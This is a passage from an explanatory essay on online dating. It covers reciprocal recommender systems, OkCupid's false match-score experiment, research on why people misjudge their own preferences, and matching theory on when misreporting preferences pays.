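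Other methods use the behaviour of similar people. The algorithm in *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (2015) scores a pair by comparing each person with the people already in contact with the other. If a woman resembles those who have exchanged messages with a particular man, her score with him rises. The method can work even if nobody knows which trait matters.

The system then has to combine two scores, one for each direction. A common choice is the harmonic mean, which for scores a and b is:

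harmonic mean = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose Joan's score for one man is 0.9 and his score for her is 0.1, while her score for a second man and his for her are both 0.4. The harmonic mean is 0.18 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. The table compares the harmonic mean with some alternatives.

| Rule | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.40 |
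| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The arithmetic mean favours the man who would probably ignore Joan. The other rules favour the mutual match, but they don't always agree. If the first man's score for Joan were 0.2, the pair's product would be 0.18, which would put him ahead of the second man, but their harmonic mean would be 0.33, which would keep him behind.

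If the scores are accurate and independent probabilities, their product is the chance of a match, so ranking by the harmonic mean instead would give Joan fewer matches. It may still be sensible if the scores are only rough or the service particularly wants to spare people rejection. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (2022) lists several more rules and notes that researchers have done relatively little to analyse them.

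Some services also predict whether people will log in to respond. According to *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026), the dating service CoupLink estimates the probabilities that one user will log in, that he will like another user, that she will log in, and that she will like him back. It combines these into what it calls a dating rate. A "date" here is a mutual like that allows two people to exchange messages, whether or not they ever meet.

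Other systems have similar targets. *User recommendation in reciprocal and bipartite social networks* (2013) judged its model by how well it recommended first contacts and replies, and Tomita and Yokoyama counted expected matches. Researchers seldom check whether people matched by these systems enjoyed meeting, let alone whether they formed a relationship.

A recommender of this kind can learn something specific to a pair. If Joan rarely contacts smokers and Ruth doesn't mind them, it can predict different responses from each woman to the same man. But it predicts their responses to his profile, which may depend on only a small part of it. OkCupid, an American dating site, once showed profiles to a small sample of users and hid the text half the time. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, concluded that the text accounted for less than 10% of what people thought of each other,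 so a system trained on these users' responses would mostly have learned their taste in photographs.

### OkCupid's experiment with false scores

The same blog post by Christian Rudder, a co-founder of OkCupid, describes a more revealing experiment. The site gave each pair of users a match percentage based on their answers to questions. Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, explains that the calculation also uses how each user would like a partner to answer each question and how much it matters to them, from irrelevant (0 points) to mandatory (250 points).

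Suppose Joan marks a question about religion as very important (50 points) and one about camping as somewhat important (10 points), and a man gives the answer she wants on religion but not on camping. He earns 50 of the 60 points, or 83%. If her answers earn 30% of his points, their match percentage is the geometric mean of the two figures, 50%. The site also lowers the percentage for pairs who have answered few of the same questions.

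Rudder says that the match percentage correlated with the length of conversations and with whether people exchanged contact details. But users could see the percentage, so they might have made more effort with people the site called good matches. To test this, OkCupid told pairs with a true match of 30% that they were a 90% match. Malysz reports that the chance of a first message rose from 14.2% to 16.9%.

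The site then took pairs whose true match was 30%, 60% or 90% and showed each pair one of those three figures at random. For the 30% and 90% figures, the table gives the chance that a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages, as reported in Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users*.

| True match | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
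| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Raising the displayed match from 30% to 90% increased the chance of a conversation by seven percentage points for pairs with a true match of 30% and by four for pairs with a true match of 90%, an average of 5.5. The chance was six points higher for a true match of 90% than for one of 30% when the site displayed 30%, and three points higher when it displayed 90%, an average of 4.5. Pairs correctly shown 90% were ten points more likely to have a conversation than pairs correctly shown 30%, and slightly more than half of that gap seems to come from suggestion.

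The rest is evidence that the questionnaire predicted something, since good matches talked more than bad ones even when both saw the same number, but what it predicted may not be compatibility. Some people give answers that would please almost anyone, so they have high match percentages with most users. The same problem makes the raw pattern metric misleading.

These figures are rough. Rudder did not publish the number of pairs, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of a three- or four-point difference is due to chance, as one reader of Wade's *Does Homogamy Matter* (2014) pointed out. The false scores also changed who sent a first message, so the kinds of people in the conversations differed somewhat between cells.

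Rudder thought the experiment showed that telling people they are a good match makes them like each other. But four messages are weak evidence of liking, and a user might send them just because they trust the site. One commenter on his post said she had sat through two-hour dates with people she found boring because the site had given them a match of over 90%. She suggested asking users a few weeks later what they thought of each other, which would have been a much better test.

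Such suggestion could help daters if chemistry appears only after two people meet, because even a meaningless score might persuade them to give each other a chance. It could also waste their time, and the experiment doesn't show which happened more often. It does show that a service can't validate a compatibility score by observing people who have seen it.

### Could richer data do better?

The 2017 speed-dating study may make prediction look harder than it is. The participants were students of nearly the same age, and Joel and colleagues expect that age, religion and social background would predict some relationship variance in a more varied group. For example, a 20-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to want a 20-year-old partner. But a dating service hardly needs machine learning to discover this, and people already sort themselves by such traits before any algorithm is used.

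The objection that four minutes is too short also applies to this study. If Joan and Carl disagree about having children, they might not find out until the fifth date. Longer acquaintance could therefore make questionnaires more useful, or less useful as shared experiences accumulate. Joel and colleagues leave this open, and the studies of couples don't resolve it.

The third possibility is that questionnaires leave out what matters. People may respond to a voice, a sense of humour or the way someone listens, and may not be able to report these things about themselves. A model would then need recordings or conversations as well as questionnaire answers.

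In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) tried to predict compatibility with a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind AI chatbots. They gave it descriptions of two participants in a speed-dating study at Columbia University and had it simulate a conversation between them. They then used the model as a "love observer" to rate how well the pair had got on, and compared these ratings with whether the real participants had matched.

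Using only information from before the dates, the simulation scored 0.60 on a measure called AUC. This means it ranked a pair who matched above a pair who didn't 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no simulated conversation, scored 0.61. Scoring people by their similarity gave 0.54. Shang and colleagues say their approach beat the alternatives, but on this information it did so only on another measure, F1, by 0.67 to 0.66.

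A score of 0.60 also doesn't show that the model predicted compatibility. Popular people and people who say yes easily match more often with everyone, so a model could reach that score by predicting only actor and partner effects. Shang and colleagues did not separate these from relationship effects. They also tested simulated crises on a dataset about divorce, where the simulation scored 0.92 and logistic regression a perfect 1.00. The answers in that dataset describe marriages, not strangers, and were so closely correlated that even ordinary regression could predict the outcome easily.

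Shang and colleagues also offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, their matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people behave more like the real ones. That is reasonable, but the hard part is simulating someone accurately. An LLM can add general knowledge of how people behave on dates, and it may infer that two hobbies go together. It can't learn from a simulated conversation how Joan laughs or whether Carl interrupts, because it was never given that information. AI matchmakers that interview their users, which a later section covers, could collect some of what is missing.

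## Why do people misjudge their own preferences when they have no reason to lie?

Asking users more questions helps a dating service only if they know the answers. They can be honest and still be wrong, because remembering a choice doesn't tell them why they made it, and what they enjoyed last year may not predict what they will enjoy next month. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with stockings, bets and CD players, so it often applies only indirectly to dating.

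### Guessing at one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one of the paper's studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

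Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Their evidence is that people who only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses about what had influenced the participants as the participants themselves did. If Joan could observe her own reasons directly, her account of them should be better than a stranger's guess. On this theory, she will still be right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, such as when she turned a man down because he was married.

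A second study is closer to dating. Half the students watched an interview in which a college teacher with a European accent behaved warmly, and half watched one in which he behaved coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent hardly differed between the versions, but most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made them find his accent and mannerisms irritating.

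A dating service that asks for feedback could easily record preferences its users don't have. Suppose Joan has a dull evening with a man from Glasgow and mistakenly reports that his accent put her off. If the service records a dislike of Scottish accents, it will exclude men she might have liked.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of the real influences were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Critics later reanalysed a related experiment and found evidence that people did have some access to their reasons, so the strongest version of the theory is doubtful. People can also be wrong about why they feel something without being wrong about the feeling itself. Joan may be right that she doesn't want a second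 date even if she is wrong about the accent.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons for their choices. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

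Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time noticed it somewhat more often than those given two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

The participants explained these false choices with as much detail, confidence and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the face they had not chosen had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, so the real choice still had some influence on their explanations.

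Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the explanation that people noticed the switch but were too polite to say so. The effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, isn't limited to photographs. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes a similar test with jam and tea, in which people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

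The choices in the experiment had no consequences, and Joan would certainly notice if the wrong man turned up for a second date. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust a fluent explanation of why someone liked a photograph. It should also worry anyone who relies on swipes. If a person will defend the opposite choice a few seconds later, she may not have much preferred either face, and a log of her swipes would make her preference look stronger than it was.

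### Predicting how a date will feel

Filling in a dating questionnaire also involves affective forecasting, or predicting one's own future feelings. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) tested such predictions with five-minute speed dates between female students and eight men. Before her date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some had seen only the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time included his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. After predicting, each woman received the other kind of information too, so all of them had both before the date.

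The women who had relied on a stranger's report made predictions with about half the error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Yet 84% of the women thought a profile would give them a more accurate forecast for a future date. The sample was small. Press reports mention 33 women, while the paper's abstract gives 25, probably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no earlier report to use.

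This result fits the earlier evidence that popularity is easier to predict than compatibility. One woman's enjoyment suggests that a man is likeable in general. The next woman apparently learns more from that than from a list of his favourite things, but it is no evidence that he would suit her in particular.

In *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found that a stranger's reaction to something can be as good a guide to our own as a friend's. People commonly believe that friends are better guides because they share our tastes.

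Forecasts can also go wrong because people forget they will get used to things. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe research on illness in which people made less extreme predictions after exercises that drew their attention to this process. Joan might overestimate how long an untidy flat would annoy her, although that is a guess based on studies of a very different subject.

People can also misjudge their preferences because they answer questions in one mood and make choices in another. Joan fills in the form calmly at home, but she may be excited, lonely or slightly drunk when she decides whether to kiss someone. Psychologists call the failure to anticipate how such states change what we want a hot–cold empathy gap. Joan's answers could be honest and still fail to predict her choices. That mismatch doesn't show whether her answers or her choices are the better guide to what she wants.

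### Preferences that depend on the question

Sometimes a person may have no settled preference until someone asks, unlike in the earlier cases, where the person had a preference or a feeling and misreported it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average.

| | Possible win | Possible loss | Expected value |
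|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4, with probability 0.99 | $1, with probability 0.01 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16, with probability 0.33 | $2, with probability 0.67 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose which one they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it. But 127 of the students, or 73%, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

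Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions. When students had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, but when they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. They were not indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preferences as fairly strong even for pairs where they later reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that pricing a bet and choosing between two bets direct attention to different things. To set a price, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. This hardly affects the safe bet, which is almost certain to pay, but it makes the long shot look far too valuable. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning and the possible loss can count for more.

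The inconsistency can be expensive. One participant chose the safe bet all three times, but in his final answers he priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this trick. The other two refused to change anything and said their answers reflected how they really felt.

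Dating apps also ask about preferences in different ways. Joan might use a slider to say how much she values ambition, and later choose between an ambitious man and a funny one. If the two answers conflict, neither is necessarily her real preference, because she may have worked out each one only when she needed it. Averaging them might not bring the app any closer to what she wants.

### Comparing profiles and meeting one person

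People can also reverse their preferences when only the number of options they see changes. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer to work in KY, a fictional computer language. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs but had an average of 4.9.

Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 on average and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 for experience and $32,700 for grades. The students knew what a good grade was, but without a comparison they had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Hsee calls this difference evaluability. A trait that is hard to judge in isolation has more influence when people compare options side by side.

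To test the explanation, Hsee asked another 202 students what they would pay for two CD players. One had better sound, with a distortion rating of 0.003% rather than 0.01%, and the other held 20 discs instead of five. Some of the students also learned the range of distortion ratings on the market. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

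| | Better sound | More discs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, range given | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw one CD player at a time would pay more for the one that held more discs when they didn't know the range of distortion ratings. The preference reversal disappeared once they knew the range and could tell whether a rating was good.

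Someone choosing between dating profiles is in much the same position as the students who saw both players. If Joan compares a man who is 178 cm tall with one who is 183 cm, the difference is easy to see and may decide whom she contacts. When she is having dinner with one of them, she can't compare their heights side by side, and she is more likely to notice whether he is listening to her. Profiles therefore make it easy to choose based on differences that may not matter later.

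Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) asked new students to predict how happy they would be in each of 12 dormitories, before a random draw decided where they would live. The students expected location and room size to matter a great deal, but these features didn't predict their happiness after they moved in. The students may have given too much weight to features that were easy to compare.

Comparison can also improve people's judgment. Seventy programs is more experience than 10, and the students who saw only one candidate couldn't take that difference into account. Comparing men could likewise help Joan notice that one answers her questions and another never does. Comparison is most likely to mislead her when the traits that are easiest to compare are not the ones she will care about when she is with one person. Profiles show few of the traits that will matter to her then.

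Showing profiles one at a time, as swiping apps do, only partly reduces the problem. Hsee and colleagues note that most decisions fall between comparing options side by side and judging each one alone, because people remember earlier options. After seeing 50 profiles, a user no longer judges the next one entirely on its own.

### Who is asking, and whether the answer has consequences

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. It can involve deliberate lying, which the next section covers, but people may also believe the flattering answer. Nisbett and Wilson chose dull topics for most of their studies partly so that participants would have little pride at stake. People have more pride at stake when asked whether looks matter more to them than kindness.

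This bias might help explain why people in the worldwide test underrated attractiveness. Some may not have wanted to seem shallow, even to themselves. Others may not have known how much looks affected them, and the survey can't distinguish the two groups. The difference matters for design because more privacy might help the first group but wouldn't help the second.

People can also answer differently when nothing depends on what they say, which researchers call hypothetical bias. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the students knew they would never play the bets. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which 14 students played for real money, after careful instructions and with three chances to consider each answer. When these students had chosen the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. The real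 stakes or the extra instruction may have reduced the inconsistency, but they didn't remove it. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the work in Las Vegas and found reversals there too, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

A user who sets an age limit on a dating form is ruling out people she hasn't met. This may be why the limits that Tawkify's clients set had so little bearing on whom they were attracted to. The clients were probably sincere, but they set their limits by imagining a typical person of a certain age, and the matchmakers then introduced them to a particular one.

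### What people can report reliably

Stated preferences can be wrong without being arbitrary. The 2008 speed-dating study found that they can stay fairly stable over a month, so a questionnaire does measure something more lasting than a mood, even if it is a mistaken belief that someone has held about herself for years.

Hsee and colleagues' work also gives a reason to trust some answers more than others. People can usually judge a familiar trait without a comparison, as the students did with grades. Yes-or-no traits are often easy too, because a person who knows both possibilities knows which is better. Whether a man smokes, has children or wants them is closer to a yes-or-no trait than how ambitious he is. Joan can probably say whether she would accept an introduction to a smoker, so a firm refusal is one of her more reliable answers.

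People can fail to notice that their opinions have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970), in which students wrote essays against their own views and then shifted towards the position they had defended. When the researchers asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. A service that wants to know whether a user's tastes have changed should repeat its original questions and compare the answers, because the user may not remember what they used to want.

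The table applies these findings to questions a dating service might ask. Its judgments are inferences from the experiments, since few researchers have tested such questions directly.

| Question for Joan | How well she can probably answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would you meet a man who smokes? | Well | The trait is familiar and needs no comparison |
| Did you enjoy last night's date? | Fairly well | She is reporting a recent feeling, though politeness may affect her answer |
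| Why didn't you like him? | Well only if the reason is obvious | She may infer a plausible cause |
| How much would you enjoy meeting this man? | Poorly from a profile | Another woman's experience may be a better guide |
| How important is ambition, from 1 to 10? | Poorly | The scale has no clear meaning, and choosing between two men may give a different answer |
| Have your tastes changed since you joined? | Poorly | She may remember her present views as her old ones |

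A service could make some of the harder questions easier by adding context, as Hsee did for the CD players. Instead of asking how important height is, it could show Joan how many nearby men each height limit would exclude. She would then have a better idea of what she was giving up, but she would still have to guess how much she would like the men who remained.

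## When does it pay to misstate preferences to a matching system?

A person who knows exactly what she wants can sometimes do better by stating something else, depending on how the system uses her answer. Economists have studied this most closely in procedures that collect everyone's rankings and then assign matches, such as those that place doctors in hospitals and pupils in schools. Few dating apps work that way, but their users face a similar temptation whenever an answer or a click affects what they see next.

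### Deferred acceptance

In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described deferred acceptance, a procedure in which one side proposes and the other holds its best offer until proposals end. Everyone submits a ranking of the people they would accept, and a computer does the rest. If men propose to women, it takes these steps:

1. Each man proposes to the first woman on his list.
2. Each woman provisionally keeps the proposer she ranks highest and rejects the others, along with anyone she didn't list.
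3. Each rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list. Each woman compares her new proposers with the man she is keeping, keeps the best of them and rejects the rest.
4. Step 3 repeats until every man without a partner has run out of women to ask. The provisional pairs then become final.

The result is always stable, meaning that nobody would rather be single than have the partner they got, and no man and woman would both rather have each other than what they got. Suppose Adam prefers Joan to the woman he ends up with. He must already have proposed to Joan, and she must have turned him down, either because she would rather be single or because she had a man she liked more. She only ever exchanges a man for one she likes more, so she still doesn't want to leave with Adam.

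A procedure is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for those who propose, but not for those who receive proposals.

### How a false list can help

Suppose two men propose to two women, and all four would rather have either partner than be single.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
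| Adam (proposes) | Joan | Ruth |
| Ben (proposes) | Ruth | Joan |
| Joan (receives) | Ben | Adam |
| Ruth (receives) | Adam | Ben |

If everyone is honest, Adam proposes to Joan and Ben proposes to Ruth. Each woman keeps her only offer, so the procedure stops after one round. Both men get their first choice and both women get their second.

Now suppose Joan lists only Ben. She rejects Adam, who then proposes to Ruth. Ruth prefers Adam to Ben, so she drops Ben, who proposes to Joan. Joan ends up with Ben, her real first choice, and Ruth with Adam. Joan's only misstatement was that she would rather be single than date Adam.

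This trick, which economists call truncation, can backfire. If Ruth had preferred Ben, she would have kept him and rejected Adam, and Joan would have ended up alone when she could have had Adam. To lie safely, Joan needs to know something about other people's preferences. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) reports that knowing the preferences of three other participants can be enough for a receiver to find a truncated list that is safe and improves their match. Someone in a small town or a circle of friends might know that much, but a user of a large dating app almost never would.

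### Roth's theorem

Someone could still gain by lying under any other procedure that always produces stable outcomes. The example has exactly two stable outcomes, one that gives both men their first choice and one that gives both women theirs, so the procedure has to pick one of them. If it picks the men's favourite, Joan can list only Ben, which leaves the women's favourite as the only stable outcome. If it picks the women's favourite, Adam can list only Joan, which leaves the men's favourite as the only stable outcome.

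Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no stable procedure can make honesty the best strategy for everyone, whatever their preferences. His proof uses three men and three women so that people can gain by reordering their lists, without leaving anyone off. But he showed that when men propose, no man can gain by lying. A rejection doesn't hurt Adam's chances with the next woman, who judges him the same way whether he asks her first or fifth, so he may as well start with the woman he wants most. Women can gain by lying about their lower choices, but not about their first.

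If a matching system doesn't have to produce stable matches, it can make honesty safe for everyone. In Roth's example, the men take turns choosing from the women still available. Each man does best by choosing his favourite, and no woman can gain by lying because her answers don't affect the result. A dating service could hardly use this procedure, since the women would be free to turn down their matches.

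Roth suggested letting students propose when they are matched with colleges. Students could then safely state their true preferences, and colleges would have less room to lie because they rank applicants partly by grades and the law already limits how they choose. In dating, neither side has such limits. Whichever side proposes, people on the other side may have a reason to lie, and nobody can check what they really prefer.

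### Why size can weaken the incentive

If everyone else is honest, only a person with more than one possible partner across the stable outcomes can gain from submitting a false list. In practice there may be very few such people. Immorlica and Mahdian, in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, cite an analysis of the American residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals. It found that only 21 of the 24,749 applicants in 1996 could have changed their own result by misreporting, assuming that all the submitted lists were honest.

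Immorlica and Mahdian proved that this can happen whenever a market is large and one side's lists are short. Suppose each man lists k women at random, with every woman equally likely to appear. The expected number of women with more than one possible partner is then at most

eᵏ⁺¹ + k²

where e is about 2.718. The number of people in the market doesn't appear in the formula. If each man lists three women, the limit is about 64 women, which is 6% of a town with 1,000 women but less than 0.1% of a city with 100,000. The formula says much less about longer lists. Residency applicants list about 15 programmes, and for k = 15 the limit is nearly nine million, far more than the number of applicants. The theorem shows that the incentive eventually fades, but the evidence that it has already faded in the residency match comes from the data.

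In *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, Kojima and Pathak (2009) extended the result to colleges that admit several students each and explained why it holds. Joan's lie worked because it set off a chain in which Adam displaced Ben and Ben then proposed to her. In a large market with short preference lists, such a chain will probably end without reaching the woman who lied, for instance when a displaced man proposes to a woman who has no other offer.

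But a large market doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. According to *Optimal truncation in matching markets*, a woman in a large market where preferences are uniformly random should cut her list heavily if everyone else is honest, and the share she should cut approaches 100% as the market grows. The length of the lists probably explains the difference. If men will consider nearly everyone, a man Joan rejects has many other women to ask, so the chain is more likely to lead back to her. A dating service whose users would each accept hundreds of people might therefore give them more reason to lie than the residency match does, although they would rarely know enough to lie effectively.

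### Misreporting when honesty is the best policy

People sometimes misreport their preferences even when they can only lose by it, so designers can't assume that the proposing side's lists are truthful. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, which use a version of deferred acceptance in which applicants propose. Some programmes offered the same place with or without funding. A large fraction of applicants ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, although the organisers had told them in several ways that honesty was safe, that nobody would publish their lists, and that the funding came with no conditions.

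Applicants may have thought that asking for less would improve their chances, as it might in a negotiation. Weaker applicants were more likely to ask for less. The true rate of misreporting could be higher than the researchers could detect, because moving a favourite programme down the list would leave no such obvious sign.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) avoided this difficulty by deciding what people should prefer. They recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just submitted their lists for the real match. Each student ranked five imaginary hospital programmes and received a gift card whose value depended on where the same algorithm placed them. The students knew how much each programme was worth and had some chance of a place at each, so the best list ran from the most valuable to the least.

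Even so, 23.3% of the students submitted a different list. Most of them put the programmes in the wrong order, and others left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who were honest. Part of this gap arose because students given low test scores by the researchers were harder to place and more likely to misreport. Misreporting was also associated with overconfidence, distrust of how hospitals rank applicants, the advice students had received, and lower scores on a reasoning test.

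These students may have wanted to avoid disappointment. For a student who hates being turned down by her first choice, falsely listing a safer option first would be rational. But many people seem not to understand the incentives. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), 29% of participants submitted their complete true ranking under deferred acceptance, compared with 28% under immediate acceptance, a rival procedure. Every acceptance is final under immediate acceptance, so naming a popular school first can waste a student's best chance. Participants were about equally honest under both procedures, even though lying can help students only under immediate acceptance.

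*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) points out that a student loses nothing by leaving a school off her list if it would certainly reject her. The same survey notes that deferred acceptance stops being strategy-proof if students can list only a few schools, because a student who fills her list with popular schools may end up with no place. An app that allows Joan only five likes a day creates a similar problem. If she doesn't return a man's like, she may be saving hers for someone more likely to respond.

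### Making honesty obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation of why people misreport when honesty is best. A procedure can be strategy-proof even though its users can't easily see that it is. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where a person could depart from it, the best result of departing is no better than the worst result of sticking to it. A person can check this without working out what others might do.

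In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is the best strategy, but not obviously so. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Joan. The worst result of bidding $100 is that she loses and gains nothing, while the best result of bidding $110 is that everyone else bids very little and she gets a bargain. To see that the extra $10 can't help her, she has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid.

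Now suppose the price rises in public until only one bidder remains. At $60, a bidder who values the item at $100 would gain nothing by leaving, and would do no worse by staying in until $100. Once the price reaches $100, she can at best break even by staying longer. Both auctions reward the honest strategy, but in this one it is obvious at every step. In experiments, people generally know not to overbid when the price rises in public, but they bid both above and below their true value in the sealed version, as Li's adviser noted in the blog post *Shengwu Li, Obviously* (2016).

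Like the sealed bid, deferred acceptance makes honesty safe for the side that proposes, but the reason isn't obvious. Suppose Adam prefers Joan to Ruth. If he ranks Joan first, at worst he ends up alone. If he ranks Ruth first instead, he might get Ruth. To see why the false list can't help, he has to understand that if Joan rejects him, he can still ask Ruth later with the same chance of success. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) proves that no stable procedure can avoid this difficulty for general preferences, even for the side that can safely be honest.

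Taking turns to choose is obviously strategy-proof, because each person can see what is left and take the best of it. If the organisers instead collect complete rankings in advance and choose on people's behalf, the outcome is the same, but it is no longer obvious that ranking honestly is the best strategy. A designer who can give up stability should therefore let people choose from what is left when their turn comes. A designer who needs stability has to rely on users to understand or trust an explanation of why honesty is best, and the evidence from Israel suggests that many won't.

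Software could also fill in the list. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that under deferred acceptance, LLM agents were much more likely than people in comparable experiments to report truthfully the preferences they were acting on. Incentives don't fully explain this, because the agents were not always more honest under another strategy-proof procedure than under one that isn't strategy-proof.

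### Do daters avoid people who might reject them?

Users of most dating sites decide whom to contact one profile at a time instead of submitting a ranking, but they can still act strategically. Suppose Joan values a date with Carl at 10 points and a date with Ben at 6, but thinks Carl has a 2% chance of replying and Ben a 30% chance. The expected value of a message is then 0.2 points for Carl and 1.8 for Ben. If she has time for only one message, she will write to Ben, and a site that infers preferences from messages will wrongly record that she prefers him.

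Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *What makes you click?*, looked for this behaviour on an online dating service. They estimated preferences from whether users who viewed a profile then contacted its owner, and devised a way to test and correct for users misstating their true preferences. They found no evidence of such strategic behaviour. This may be because an email takes little effort and rejection usually comes as silence, so Joan could write to both men. The result supports using first messages as evidence of whom people want to meet, at least on a site like this one. It may not apply to apps that limit the number of likes.

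In *Matching and sorting in online dating* (2010), the same researchers used estimated preferences to simulate the matches deferred acceptance would have produced. These were similar to the matches users had actually made on the site, which were approximately efficient, meaning there was little room to make some users better off without making others worse off. By searching and writing to each other, users had apparently done about as well as a central matchmaker with the same information would have.

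The simulation also predicted that husbands and wives tend to resemble each other. The computer could pair anyone with anyone, so preferences alone can produce much of this resemblance, which some researchers attribute to whom people happen to meet, for example at work or university. Preferences didn't produce all of it, since some similarities were stronger in real marriages than in the simulation.

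These findings suggest that the site is efficient, but only when judged by preferences inferred from responses to profiles. If those preferences poorly predict whom people like in person, both the simulated and the real matches could be stable by that measure and still disappoint people when they meet.

### Virtual roses

Even an honest dater can have trouble convincing others that he is interested. Suppose a popular man writes to 50 women and seriously wants to date five of them. If Joan receives one of his messages, she has only a 10% chance of being among the five. She may not bother to reply, even if she is the one he likes most. Writing "I'm really interested" doesn't help him, because he could write it to all 50.

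Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, tested a solution in an online dating market. They randomly gave each participant either two or eight virtual roses to attach to date requests. Roses were free, but each could go to only one person. If the popular man has two roses and sends them to the women he likes most, Joan can learn far more from a rose than from his message.

Attaching a rose substantially increased the chance that the recipient would accept. Participants chose who got their roses, so they could have picked people who were likely to say yes anyway. But *Propose with a Rose?* (Lee, Niederle and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study, also reported that people with more roses had more of their offers accepted. Their choice of recipients can't easily explain that, because the people who got eight roses were selected at random.

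The same version reported that the effect came from offers to people less desirable than the sender. This fits the idea that roses work by making interest believable. Joan has good reason to doubt the interest of the man with 50 messages, but a popular recipient has little reason to doubt a less popular sender's interest.

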